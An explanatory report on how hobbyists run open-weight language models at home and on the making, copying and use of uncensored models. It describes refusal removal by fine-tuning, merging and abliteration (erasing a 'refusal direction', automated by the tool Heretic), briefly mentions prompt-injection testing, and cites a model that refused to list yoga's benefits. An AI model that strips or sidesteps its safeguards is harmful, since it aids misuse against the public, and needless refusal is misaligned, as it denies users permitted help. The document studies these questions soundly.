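# Safety norms and practices among hobbyists who run language models on their own computers

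## Who runs language models at home, and what would count as a safety norm among them?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most people use one through a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, where the model runs on a company's servers. Several developers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run or alter. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on its user's own hardware.

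Running a language model at home became practical in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program meant to run Meta's LLaMA model on a MacBook. A hobby grew up around the program, which Gerganov described in his first notes as one evening's work that might not function correctly. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes those notes in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*.

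Nobody outside the hobby supervises people who run language models at home. The owner of the machine decides whether the model refuses anything, how much of a companion it becomes, whether it may run commands on the computer, and whose files to trust. Any safety rules these hobbyists share are norms, which are written or unwritten rules that members of a group expect one another to follow.

### From download to conversation

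Hobbyists usually look first on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models much as GitHub hosts code. A developer's original release is often too large for a home computer, so they tend to download a quantised copy, which stores each weight at lower precision. These copies commonly use GGUF, a format that puts the weights, some settings and usually a chat template in a single file. The template is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted 176,000 public GGUF models on the site in May 2026. About 5,100 new ones appeared each month over the winter, rising to about 9,200 a month in March and April.

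The model file a hobbyist downloads was often made by someone other than the developer who trained the model. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of them repackage other people's models into formats that are easy to run, and the company says they now steer a good part of what typical users can run. A hobbyist who trusts a model is therefore often trusting both the developer who trained it and the person who repackaged it, and may know only one of them by name.

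The set-up also includes two programs, an engine and a front end. The engine, such as llama.cpp or Ollama, loads the file into memory and does the computing. The user talks to the model through the front end. Open WebUI is a front end that looks much like a commercial chatbot, while SillyTavern is designed for people who want the model to play characters.

A computer's memory determines which models it can run. A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.03 billion parameters. At 32 bits per weight it needs 8.03 × 32 ÷ 8, or 32.1 gigabytes, which is more than most home computers have available. A popular quantisation setting reduces the average to 4.89 bits per weight, so the model needs 8.03 × 4.89 ÷ 8, or 4.9 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary laptop and leaves a little memory for the conversation itself.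 These results match the sizes in *quantize*, llama.cpp's guide to its conversion tool. The same setting shrinks the 70-billion-parameter version from 280.9 to 43.1 gigabytes, small enough for an enthusiast with two large graphics cards to run.

Quantisation also makes models faster. In the guide's tests, the small model produced about 72 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second at 4.89 bits, against 29 at 16 bits. Some accuracy is lost, and how much depends on the model and the method. Hobbyists no longer need to calculate whether a model will fit their chip, because in June 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a filter that lists only the models that will.

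### What disappears when the model comes home

Developers train some of a hosted chatbot's safeguards into the model's weights, mainly the tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone who downloads the model gets these too. The other safeguards are part of the service around the model and run on the company's servers, so they aren't included in the download.

| Safeguard | Hosted chatbot | Local model |
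|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present in the weights | Still present, until someone alters the weights |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The provider runs them | None, unless the user installs one |
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider can log and review conversations | None by default; conversations stay on the machine |
| Account bans | The provider can cut a user off | There is no account to close |
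| Age checks | The provider can ask for or estimate a user's age | Nobody asks |
| Fixes and withdrawal | The provider can change or retire the model for everyone | Old copies go on working |

Makers of hobbyist software present much of the right-hand column as a selling point. The llama.cpp home page advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits" (telemetry is the automatic reporting of usage to a program's makers). Users can have legitimate reasons to want this. In *Safe at Home*, Binnie (2026) writes as a security professional who studies attacks on language models and can do so offline without breaching a cloud provider's terms of service.

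Trained refusals are the only safeguard that remains when a model runs on a home computer instead of a hosted service, and someone who has the weights can remove them. Uncensored models, altered so that they seldom or never refuse a request, are also in circulation. Many people run models locally precisely because the file never changes without their knowledge, but this also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw cannot repair the copies people already have (last row of the table).

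### Where hobbyists gather

The largest meeting place is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's model that now covers every model people can run themselves. It had passed 500,000 members, according to TokenFeed's *rlocalllama hits 500k users launches discord for the serious crowd*. A sister forum, r/LocalLLM, had about 279,000 members in 2026, about 182,000 of whom had joined within a year, according to The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM*. People who use models for role-play or companionship have their own forum, r/SillyTavernAI.

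The r/SillyTavernAI page does not show a current membership figure because Reddit stopped displaying such figures in September 2025. According to Tubefilter's *Reddit is revamping its metrics to emphasize content creation* (2025), Reddit replaced them with weekly visitors and weekly contributions, reasoning that a member count mostly reflects a forum's age. The 500,000 and 279,000 figures are best read as rough signs of scale, since they include people who joined and never came back and leave out people who read without joining.

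Hobbyists also talk in Discord servers, chat rooms that outsiders mostly cannot search. The r/LocalLLaMA moderators opened a new one, with a bot for trying out models, after a former moderator deleted the old one. On Hugging Face, which had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025, people ask questions and request new versions on each model's discussion pages. Users of the software that runs the models report faults and argue over default settings in GitHub issues, the public to-do lists of programming projects. One such project, llama.cpp, has more than 123,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

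### What the main study of r/LocalLLaMA found

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the fullest picture of these users. The researchers collected what r/LocalLLaMA's members wrote between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. After removing bots, trivial comments and anything a user or moderator had deleted, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments.

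The team used topic modelling to choose threads because there were too many posts to read closely. Software converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped posts with similar numbers. This produced 56 topics. The team kept 23 that were relevant to its questions, along with some threads that fitted no topic. It started with the posts that had the most comments and discarded discussions that dealt only with closed models, hardware or operating-system problems. One researcher then read the selected threads, labelled passages by theme, and met regularly with the others to debate the labels.

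It is unclear how much that researcher read. The paper reports a sample of 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The first post count matches the breakdown by topic (55 posts on openness and adoption, 79 on development). The smaller comment total may include only labeled comments, but Lee and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. The discrepancy has little effect on their account of which motives exist, but it is a good reason not to turn their counts into percentages of the community.

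Control was one recurring motive. Members complained that hosted models changed without notice. One said updates had broken working routines, and another got wildly different answers to the same prompt. Privacy was a second motive, and 89 of the 129 passages on that theme concerned sensitive data. One member worked with therapists and needed to keep patients' conversations on local machines. Others used local models for delicate matters and ChatGPT for quick, unimportant questions.

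Members reached different conclusions about whether running models at home saves money. One had processed eight billion tokens for about $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. Another estimated that an Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years to recover its price compared with using OpenAI's model. Local models are cheap for people who already own the hardware and have a lot of routine text to process. Members acknowledged that hosted services were often the better choice for very long documents.

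The pleasure of building things was the most common motive by label count, after the debates about what "open source" means. Lee and colleagues filed 284 passages under tinkering, most about tools members had made, such as a program that reads the owner's news feed each morning and reorders it by interest. Because an extra experiment costs almost nothing once the machine is paid off, people try things they would not try on a metered service. Members also defended uncensored models and distrusted regulation.

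The forum's members include casual users, enthusiasts and industry practitioners, and some sell customised models or installations to businesses. Some of the forum's advice therefore comes from professionals with clients to protect, and hobbyists may not share their habits.

Lee and colleagues filed only 20 passages under risk, out of more than 1,200 in the part of their analysis that dealt with openness and adoption. The low number is weak evidence about how much members worry, because Lee and colleagues chose those threads for purposes other than studying safety. Their data also end in January 2025, before hobbyists had much reason to think about agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act. In *local llms are ready for real work*, The Lurk Report, a newsletter that follows the forum, describes a change of mood by spring 2026. Members had moved from asking whether a model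 would run to asking what they should trust it with, including whether an agent that can execute commands should have access to a real machine.

### Three tests for a norm

Whether a safety rule is stated, practised and enforced is better evidence of what the group expects than individual forum posts are. It is as easy to find somebody on a forum recommending caution as somebody boasting of having none.

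A rule is stated when people present it to others as an expectation in forum rules, documentation, a model card (the description page published with a model) or recurring advice. PulseAugur, a site that summarises forum posts, describes a discussion on r/LocalLLaMA urging people to test their models against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text a model reads, before connecting them to tools. According to the summary, users give such tests less attention than performance. One person's appeal of this kind only proposes a norm. It becomes a stated norm when other members routinely repeat it to newcomers.

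Evidence of practice has to come from sources that record behaviour, such as repository files, published settings, internet scans and surveys. Default settings make this evidence harder to interpret. If a program ships with a safe setting that most users never open, nearly everyone complies, but not because of a norm. Compliance that takes some effort is much better evidence of a norm.

Enforcement means that people who break a rule face some penalty. Reddit's content policy distinguishes the explicit rules that a forum's moderators enforce from the votes and discussion through which members implicitly shape its culture. Both count as enforcement, though having a post deleted is a heavier penalty than being scolded. Lee and colleagues record an example of the lighter kind, in which a commenter told a developer that a program should collect usage data only from people who opt in, with the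 setting off by default.

Hobbyists say that quantised files should be checked for quality, but they don't do this consistently. Quantisation can damage a model, so members of r/LocalLLaMA ask whoever shares a quantised file for benchmark results. Lee and colleagues found volunteers pooling their own measurements at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, but they also found that people often share quantised models without any standardised evaluation. The usual penalty for ignoring the expectation is an awkward question in the comments.

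By contrast, the moderators had to enforce the forum's rule against self-promotion because so many members did not follow it voluntarily. According to AI-Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs*, members broke this rule more than any other until the moderators introduced automatic removal and a minimum "karma", the score that Reddit users earn from other people's votes. A week later, complaints from users had dropped sharply. The effect may not have lasted. 0dev's *Reddit Users Complain About Low-Quality AI Posts in r/LocalLLaMA Subreddit* summarises a member's complaint that poor AI-written posts had flooded back after a brief improvement under a new rule.

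The episode concerned advertising rather than safety, but it shows the limits of moderation. Moderators can police posts quickly and automatically, but they can't police what members do with models in private. A norm about private use has to work through reputation, software defaults or conscience.

### What forums and download counts leave out

Nobody has a reliable count of local users or a record of what they do, because engines without telemetry send no usage data to their makers. The few users who post are self-selected, and a small core of them writes much of the discussion. In the sample that Lee and colleagues describe, the median participant left a single comment. Lee and colleagues also favoured busy threads, which skews the sample further towards subjects that people enjoy arguing about. Reddit's users skew young and male, and the forum has no systematic information on who its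 members are.

Enforcement is especially hard to study because posts that broke a rule are among the most likely to be deleted, and researchers leave out deleted posts for good ethical reasons. An archive without rule-breaking posts may come from a forum whose moderators diligently removed them. On Discord, a server's entire history can disappear at once, as happened with r/LocalLLaMA's first official server.

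Download counts, the most quoted measure of a model's popularity, do not show how many people use it. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that fetch only a file's details. It counts each GGUF file separately, so a person who copies a repository holding the same model in ten sizes adds ten downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the site also counts repeat downloads by the same user. Automated software tests that fetch a model on every run increase the count further, especially for small models.

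Much of the download traffic has nothing to do with chatting at home. theCUBE Research looked at repositories that state how large their models are and found that 83% of all their downloads to date were of models below one billion parameters. People mostly use models that small for jobs such as search, tagging and document processing. Download counts can also understate home use, since one download can serve its owner for years and a copy passed between friends on a memory stick is never counted. Lambert and Brand (2026) use downloads to compare open models with one another, alongside counts of derivative models and shares of the hosting market. The errors partly cancel out in such comparisons because they affect every model to some degree, but they do not cancel out in estimates of how many people run a particular model at home.

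## How are uncensored models made, copied and used?

Makers of uncensored models remove trained refusals by fine-tuning, abliteration or merging. Most people who run such a model probably just downloaded it finished, often as a compressed copy that someone else had made from the original.

### Three routes to a model that seldom refuses

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Models learn to refuse partly from sample conversations in which an assistant declines, and a maker can weaken this tendency by retraining on conversations in which the assistant always answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of training data in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. "De-aligned" data are ordinary conversations with the refusals and moralising deleted. "Toxic" data contain harmful answers for the model to imitate. Of the 637 models they could link to such data,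 183 used de-aligned data and 454 (about 70%) used toxic data.

Fine-tuning can be cheap. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used it to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

Abliteration edits the weights directly. It needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance to combine one model's lack of refusals with another's skill at reasoning. The merged model tends to answer harmful prompts at a rate between those of the original models. In one case that Lin and colleagues tested, the original models answered 85% and 47% of harmful prompts, and the merged model answered 58%.

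Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and used the models' pages to determine how almost all of them were made. They also sampled 12 models from each group and tested each one, along with the model it was based on, with 55 harmful prompts.

| How the maker produced it | Models | Prompts the parent model answered | Prompts the new model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
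| Fine-tuning or training | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Compressing an uncensored model | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |

Twelve models per group are too few to rank the routes. The test was also crude, since it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, even a useless one. The table does show that small quantised (compressed) copies refuse about as rarely as the originals.

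### Refusal as a direction

Abliteration grew out of research into how models work internally. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond to a direction in that space, and shifting the activity along that direction increases or decreases the concept's influence on the model's output.

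In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found one direction in this activity that largely controlled refusal. When they erased the activity along that direction, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had refused. When they added activity along it, the models refused harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers then showed that editing a model's weights can have the same effect as erasing the activity while the model runs. The edit is permanent and is included in every copy of the edited file.

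The edit's effect varied by model and sometimes depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions that open a conversation). The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model complied with 4% of harmful test requests with Meta's default system prompt and 63% without it. The edited version of Alibaba's largest Qwen model complied with nearly 80% with or without a system prompt. Llama 2's dependence on the prompt hardly matters at home, because the user writes the system prompt.

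Later papers found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, some because they were harmful and others because they were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The sets had clearly different directions, but pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

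Removing the safety direction was more selective. The models refused far fewer harmful requests and mistakenly refused far fewer harmless ones, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. An abliterated model can therefore still reply that it needs more details or cannot do something.

A model uncensored by editing its weights may still detect that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues which found that a model's internal representation of harm is separable from its refusal. Zhao and colleagues showed this with prompts that trick a model into answering, so it is a reasonable guess, but not a finding, that the same holds after the weights are edited.

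### Many makers, few copiers

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for keywords that suggest a model is uncensored, crawled the pages of 15 prolific makers and collected 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files). GPT-5 then sorted these and rejected 30% as false hits. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 for each original), 547 merges and 178 datasets, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These numbers are approximate because no human checked the sorting and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate.

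Making and copying uncensored models are mostly separate hobbies. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers, of whom 61% had published a single model and 24% also repackaged models. Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts that repackage other people's models produced 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, which together make up 52% of the 8,164 counted. The owner of the third account claims to belong to the team behind the first, and those two accounts produced 40% of the copies.

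The largest redistributor takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions with users, so users decide much of what it copies. The third-largest has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and only a small share are uncensored. Businesses use the same network of makers and redistributors. The chat service Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker, and community accounts produced 73 copies of it.

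Downloads are also concentrated, with 20 accounts serving 86% of those tracked across the 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj collected up to September 2025. The repositories together had 43.1 million downloads, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. This suggests that the thousands of uncensored models account for a small share of open-weight model downloads.

It is less clear how much of that traffic goes to the compressed copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10% of downloads to quantised models, but the largest redistributor, which specialises in quantised copies, accounted for 21.5% of all downloads in the same study. The figures conflict, probably because Sokhansanj inferred quantisation from incomplete labels and counted unlabelled models as full precision.

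### What one automated tool changed

Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The increase coincided with the release of Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, which until then had required a working knowledge of a model's internals. 10a Labs found no models credited to Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output.

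Heretic accounts for only part of the rise. By early 2026 it was used to make 54% of new originals. At the new rate, that leaves about 155 a month from other methods, well above the old total of 89. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, because 38% of originals have no label identifying the tool. Others may come from people who would have used an older method if Heretic had not existed.

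The number of makers grew from about 640 to 1,055 over the same period. About half of Heretic's users published more than one model, compared with 25% to 31% of people who used fine-tuning.

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU. Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026) reported 8,159 models labelled "abliterated" in September 2026. The 2026 totals must include many copies, since 10a Labs had found only 3,471 original uncensored models of all kinds by March.

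Most uncensored models suit home computers. Models with three to eight billion parameters make up 41% of 10a Labs' collection. Makers build on whatever good models are available. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and for about half from mid-2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family.

### The arithmetic of a takedown

The account with 936 of the 8,164 copies, or about 11%, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not explain why, so the owner may have deleted it. Without those copies, the average falls from 2.4 copies per original to 2.1. In early 2026 people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models a month, enough to replace the missing number in about a month.

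A user who wants one particular model loses access to it only if no other account offers a copy that runs on their hardware. Even then, somebody can make a new copy as long as the original is online. 10a Labs asserts that the removed account's copies remain available elsewhere but did not trace them. In a related measurement, Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites for their 11,598 models and found 3,826, or 33%. That count excludes copies on private disks.

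Removing a maker from Hugging Face achieves less than removing a redistributor. One maker's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 copies in other people's accounts, and those copies would remain if the maker's account were removed. Removing the largest redistributor would eliminate 36% of all compressed copies at once, so 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain. But the originals would remain, and converting them again is routine work that many accounts already do.

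### How uncensored are they?

Keyword searches can pick up models whose makers never touched their refusals, a particular problem for Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories. The search terms included "uncensored" and "abliterated", but also "roleplay" and "role-play", which would match the page of a model trained on fiction to stay in character, even if its maker removed no safeguards. Later filters checked that each repository held a text-generating model, but not whether its maker had removed safeguards.

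The paper gives no breakdown by search term, so the number of deliberate removals is unknown. If 30% of the results were false hits, the rate 10a Labs found in its own search, about 6,000 repositories would remain. The true figure could easily be lower because of the role-play terms.

Sokhansanj's test of the models themselves is stronger evidence. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.3% of a sample of 300. Model size made little difference, and some 14-billion-parameter models did as well as others with 70 billion.

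These results apply to models advertised as not refusing requests. Of the 20 modified models, 18 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the role-play repositories.

The "unsafe" requests also varied widely. Some were for a drug recipe or a script for defrauding elderly people. Nearly half tested compliance with Chinese regulations, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which many users outside China would expect any model to write. The modified models did not always comply, and they complied least often with requests for prejudiced content. About 3% of their replies were errors or gibberish, which the unmodified models never produced.

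Lin and colleagues used the relationships between models, as well as keywords, to find uncensored ones. They built a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, linking each model to the models and data used to make it. They then trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose status they already knew. A model made from an uncensored one and trained on toxic data is probably uncensored too, even if its maker does not say so on its page. The classifier was about 99% accurate on the labelled models. The researchers also directly tested 84 models identified as uncensored and confirmed all of them.

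Their definition, however, includes any model without safeguards, even one that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation. Their download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for models that someone has modified to remove refusals.

### What programmers build

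10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 applications, or about 6%, and nine were dedicated malware generators. Developers seem to choose models for convenience. One family, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its inclusion in the library of the popular engine Ollama. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the rise began before Heretic existed.

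A language model labelled 411 of these applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, and again no human checked the labels. There was no label for harmless applications, so even a program that summarises documents would be labelled ambiguous at best. The 75% is therefore not evidence that anything is wrong with those projects.

The 25% is also hard to interpret. The collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all 266 were labeled malicious, 145 applications of other types must have been too. 10a Labs' definition includes content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover an ordinary adult chatbot.

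Human reviewers reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reading the documentation and code of GitHub projects and found 229 that ran on uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and 14, or 6%, malicious, and they classified all 14 as sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies searched at different times and in different ways, so the gap does not measure GPT-5's error, but it does show that the figure depends heavily on who applies the label and what the label means.

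10a Labs' split is evidence that a noticeable number of projects openly advertise harmful purposes, but it cannot show that a quarter of users have them. The applications average seven stars each, which suggests that many have few users besides their developers. The data also exclude people who load an uncensored model into a general front end such as SillyTavern.

### What people use them for

Nobody has measured what people do with uncensored models at home. The closest evidence is what the models' makers and online services offer. Lin and colleagues searched the models' pages for descriptive tags and examined 52 web services they confirmed were running uncensored models. A model or service can appear in several rows.

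| Purpose | Models that advertise it (of 11,598) | Web services that offer it (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored chat | 5,056 | 15 |
| Sexual role-play | 3,446 | 37 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 8 |
| Hacking and malicious code | 413 | 10 |

Makers advertised sexual role-play about eight times as often as hacking. This ratio measures supply rather than use, and it counts popular models repeatedly because three-quarters of the list are compressed copies. Still, the difference is large, and the web services show a similar pattern. Fiction and sexual role-play are probably among the main uses at home too, although some of the web services' customers never run a model themselves.

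The 257 cybersecurity tools on GitHub are some evidence of security work, but the count doesn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Binnie's offline study of attacks on language models is a legitimate example. Criminals can use the same abilities, which are improving. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

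Annoyance at needless refusals is a common explanation for the use of uncensored models, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a forum thread titled *Completely uncensored Qwen3.6 released for FreeBSD*, one member called uncensored models the only serious way to run a language model. Another tried the model and confirmed that it would discuss anything, but decided that they didn't need that, though some people might. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models aimed at coding, medicine or security, fields in which legitimate questions often trigger refusals. The complaint also has a technical basis, since Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated mistaken refusals.

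Some people object on principle to a company deciding what a model will discuss. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that the power of a few companies over what is acceptable creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Guézennec uses an uncensored model in training courses, where he puts the same question to it and to Claude so that the audience can see what safety training does.

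Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build one. These listings are advertising and advice, and the number of crimes behind them is unknown. The researchers also describe a sexual role-play website with more than 14,000 active users, where people had reportedly shared prompts depicting child sexual abuse.

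WYSU's report describes its cases as anecdotes. Someone in a chat room sympathetic to Islamic State claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Both cases show that people with criminal aims know about these models, but not that a model gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

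## What do makers and hosts of uncensored models require of one another?

Makers of uncensored models expect users to take responsibility for how they use the models. They expect other makers to credit borrowed work and to be honest about test results. Hosting websites ban some content outright, though in several known cases banned material has stayed online.

### The user answers for the output

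Eric Hartford, the programmer behind the Dolphin models, made the best-known early case for uncensored models in the May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Hartford complained that popular chat models shared the moral and political outlook of the companies that trained them, and that their refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderous villain. Hartford argued that a model on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks. The essay left room for safeguards, since people who wanted a particular set of values could train them into an uncensored model themselves. The cards for Hartford's early models compared the models to a knife, a gun, a lighter and a car, and stated that users were responsible for anything they did with them.

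Makers still write much the same way. These examples come from web searches, not a ranking by downloads, so they show the wording but not how common it is. The maker of *GLM-5 744B Abliterated (FP8)* offers the model for research only and tells users they are responsible for using it appropriately. The card for *GLM 5.3 Flash Uncensored AWQ* has a disclaimer, headed "read before use", that the model will comply with harmful and illegal requests that the original would have refused.

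Nobody can enforce a research-only condition, because the maker never learns who downloaded the file or what they did with it. A blunter disclaimer at least gives people information they can act on. Someone who chose a file because it fitted their graphics card will learn from it that the model has almost no safeguards left.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA gave similar reasons in the threads that Lee and colleagues read. They called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They said open models let them set their own safety standards. Some defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. They did not think regulation could solve the problem of bad actors, who would exist with or without the models.

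That last argument shows that restricting models cannot end misuse. It does not settle whether easy access increases misuse, which is what people who make or study these models disagree about.

Programmers disagree about this too. In a Hacker News thread about Heretic, the program that automates abliteration, a user of local models argued that companies say "safety" when they mean their own interests, while users want as much knowledge and ability from a model as they can get. Another member looked up the requests that Heretic uses by default to find a model's refusals, and found that they included requests for help with abusing a child and with teaching children to harm themselves.

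Defenders of the program answered that such requests provoke the strongest refusals, so a change that removes those will also remove milder ones. A critic replied that, by default, Heretic would help a model plan a terrorist attack but leave political censorship in place. Sokhansanj's tests of other uncensored models, which included many requests on subjects restricted in China, suggest that the critic was wrong about censorship. But the critic was right that the program does not separate needless refusals from sensible ones. Another member worried that removing all of a model's values would provoke heavy-handed regulation.

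### What critics say about the comparison with a tool

Samuel Hunter objects that a model, unlike a knife, can encourage the person using it. Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that has demonstrated abliterated models to members of Congress. In WYSU's report, he describes models that cheerfully praised the idea of building a bomb, and worries about the effect on someone with no other social connections.

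Hunter offers a demonstration and an imagined user, which don't show how often this happens or whether it changes what anyone does. The cheerful tone probably comes from the model's original training as a friendly assistant, which abliteration mostly leaves intact. If so, a model with its refusals removed still encourages its users, so it isn't a neutral source of information.

Weidmann, Heretic's author, told NPR that a language model is an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals use models because models are tools. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". Neither reply addresses Hunter's point, because a search engine doesn't congratulate people on their plans. Weidmann's argument about power is stronger. He told NPR that existing power structures will become permanent if only powerful institutions can use unrestricted models.

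Weidmann also claims that most of the demand for these models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based largely on Stokel-Walker's article. Lin and colleagues found that makers mainly advertise their models for chat and sexual fiction. These uses may well be harmless, but they do not support Weidmann's claim, because few people would call them research.

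Some professionals need a model that will handle dangerous material. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they contained malicious commands, so the team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* presents the episode as a lesson about who controls a model. The account does not mention an uncensored version of GLM-5.2, so the episode is a better argument for open weights than for removing refusals.

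Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help defenders investigate weaknesses, but he objects to how easily everyone else can get them. He told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but Woodward distinguishes this from offering finished models to the whole world. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further and doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, particularly because makers lose control of a model once they release it.

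Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between complete developer control and the removal of nearly every restriction, so that users could customise a model without losing all of its safeguards. Such a model would suit the novelist in Hartford's essay and the security team at Hugging Face, but it would not satisfy people who object on principle to a developer setting any limits.

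### The Reaper dispute

Makers are much stricter about how they treat one another's work. In April 2026 several members of the community accused one of the most popular publishers of uncensored models of copying Heretic. Together, the publisher's 22 models had more than five million downloads a month, although Hugging Face's counting method inflates such figures. On the model cards, the publisher claimed no refusals in 465 test requests and "zero capability loss". When people asked about the methods and tools, the publisher replied that they were private.

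The accusers presented their evidence in *reaper-abliteration analysis*. It is named after a program that had appeared under the publisher's name in February and had since disappeared from the sites that hosted it. The accusers recovered six of the program's eight known versions from a download server and reconstructed a seventh from a security company's records.

The program contained files with the same names as all seven of Heretic's, and 31 of its functions had identical names. Heretic recognises refusals by searching for 32 phrases, and 30 of them reappeared exactly, including some that were misspelt or cut short. The author of the copy had also left a comment explaining that one list was arranged so as not to match "any fork" line for line. (A fork is a modified copy of a program.)

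Weidmann examined the recovered code and concluded "with certainty" that somebody had plagiarised Heretic and then probably used a language model to disguise it. Heretic's licence, the AGPL, allows anyone to copy and change the program if they keep the original copyright notices, state that they have modified it, and release their version under the same licence. The copy had none of Heretic's notices and came with a different licence that forbids commercial use.

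The accusers also measured how closely the publisher's edits to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, matched those in a version published by Heretic's author. The median was 0.966 on a scale where 1 means that two edits point in exactly the same direction. New runs of Heretic on the same model never scored above 0.862. This is good evidence that the publisher's version drew on the published Heretic model, and not just on the same general method.

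The case is weaker for the other 21 models. The publisher never said which program had made them, and the accusers acknowledge assuming it was this one. They point out that new versions of the program appeared around the same time as new models.

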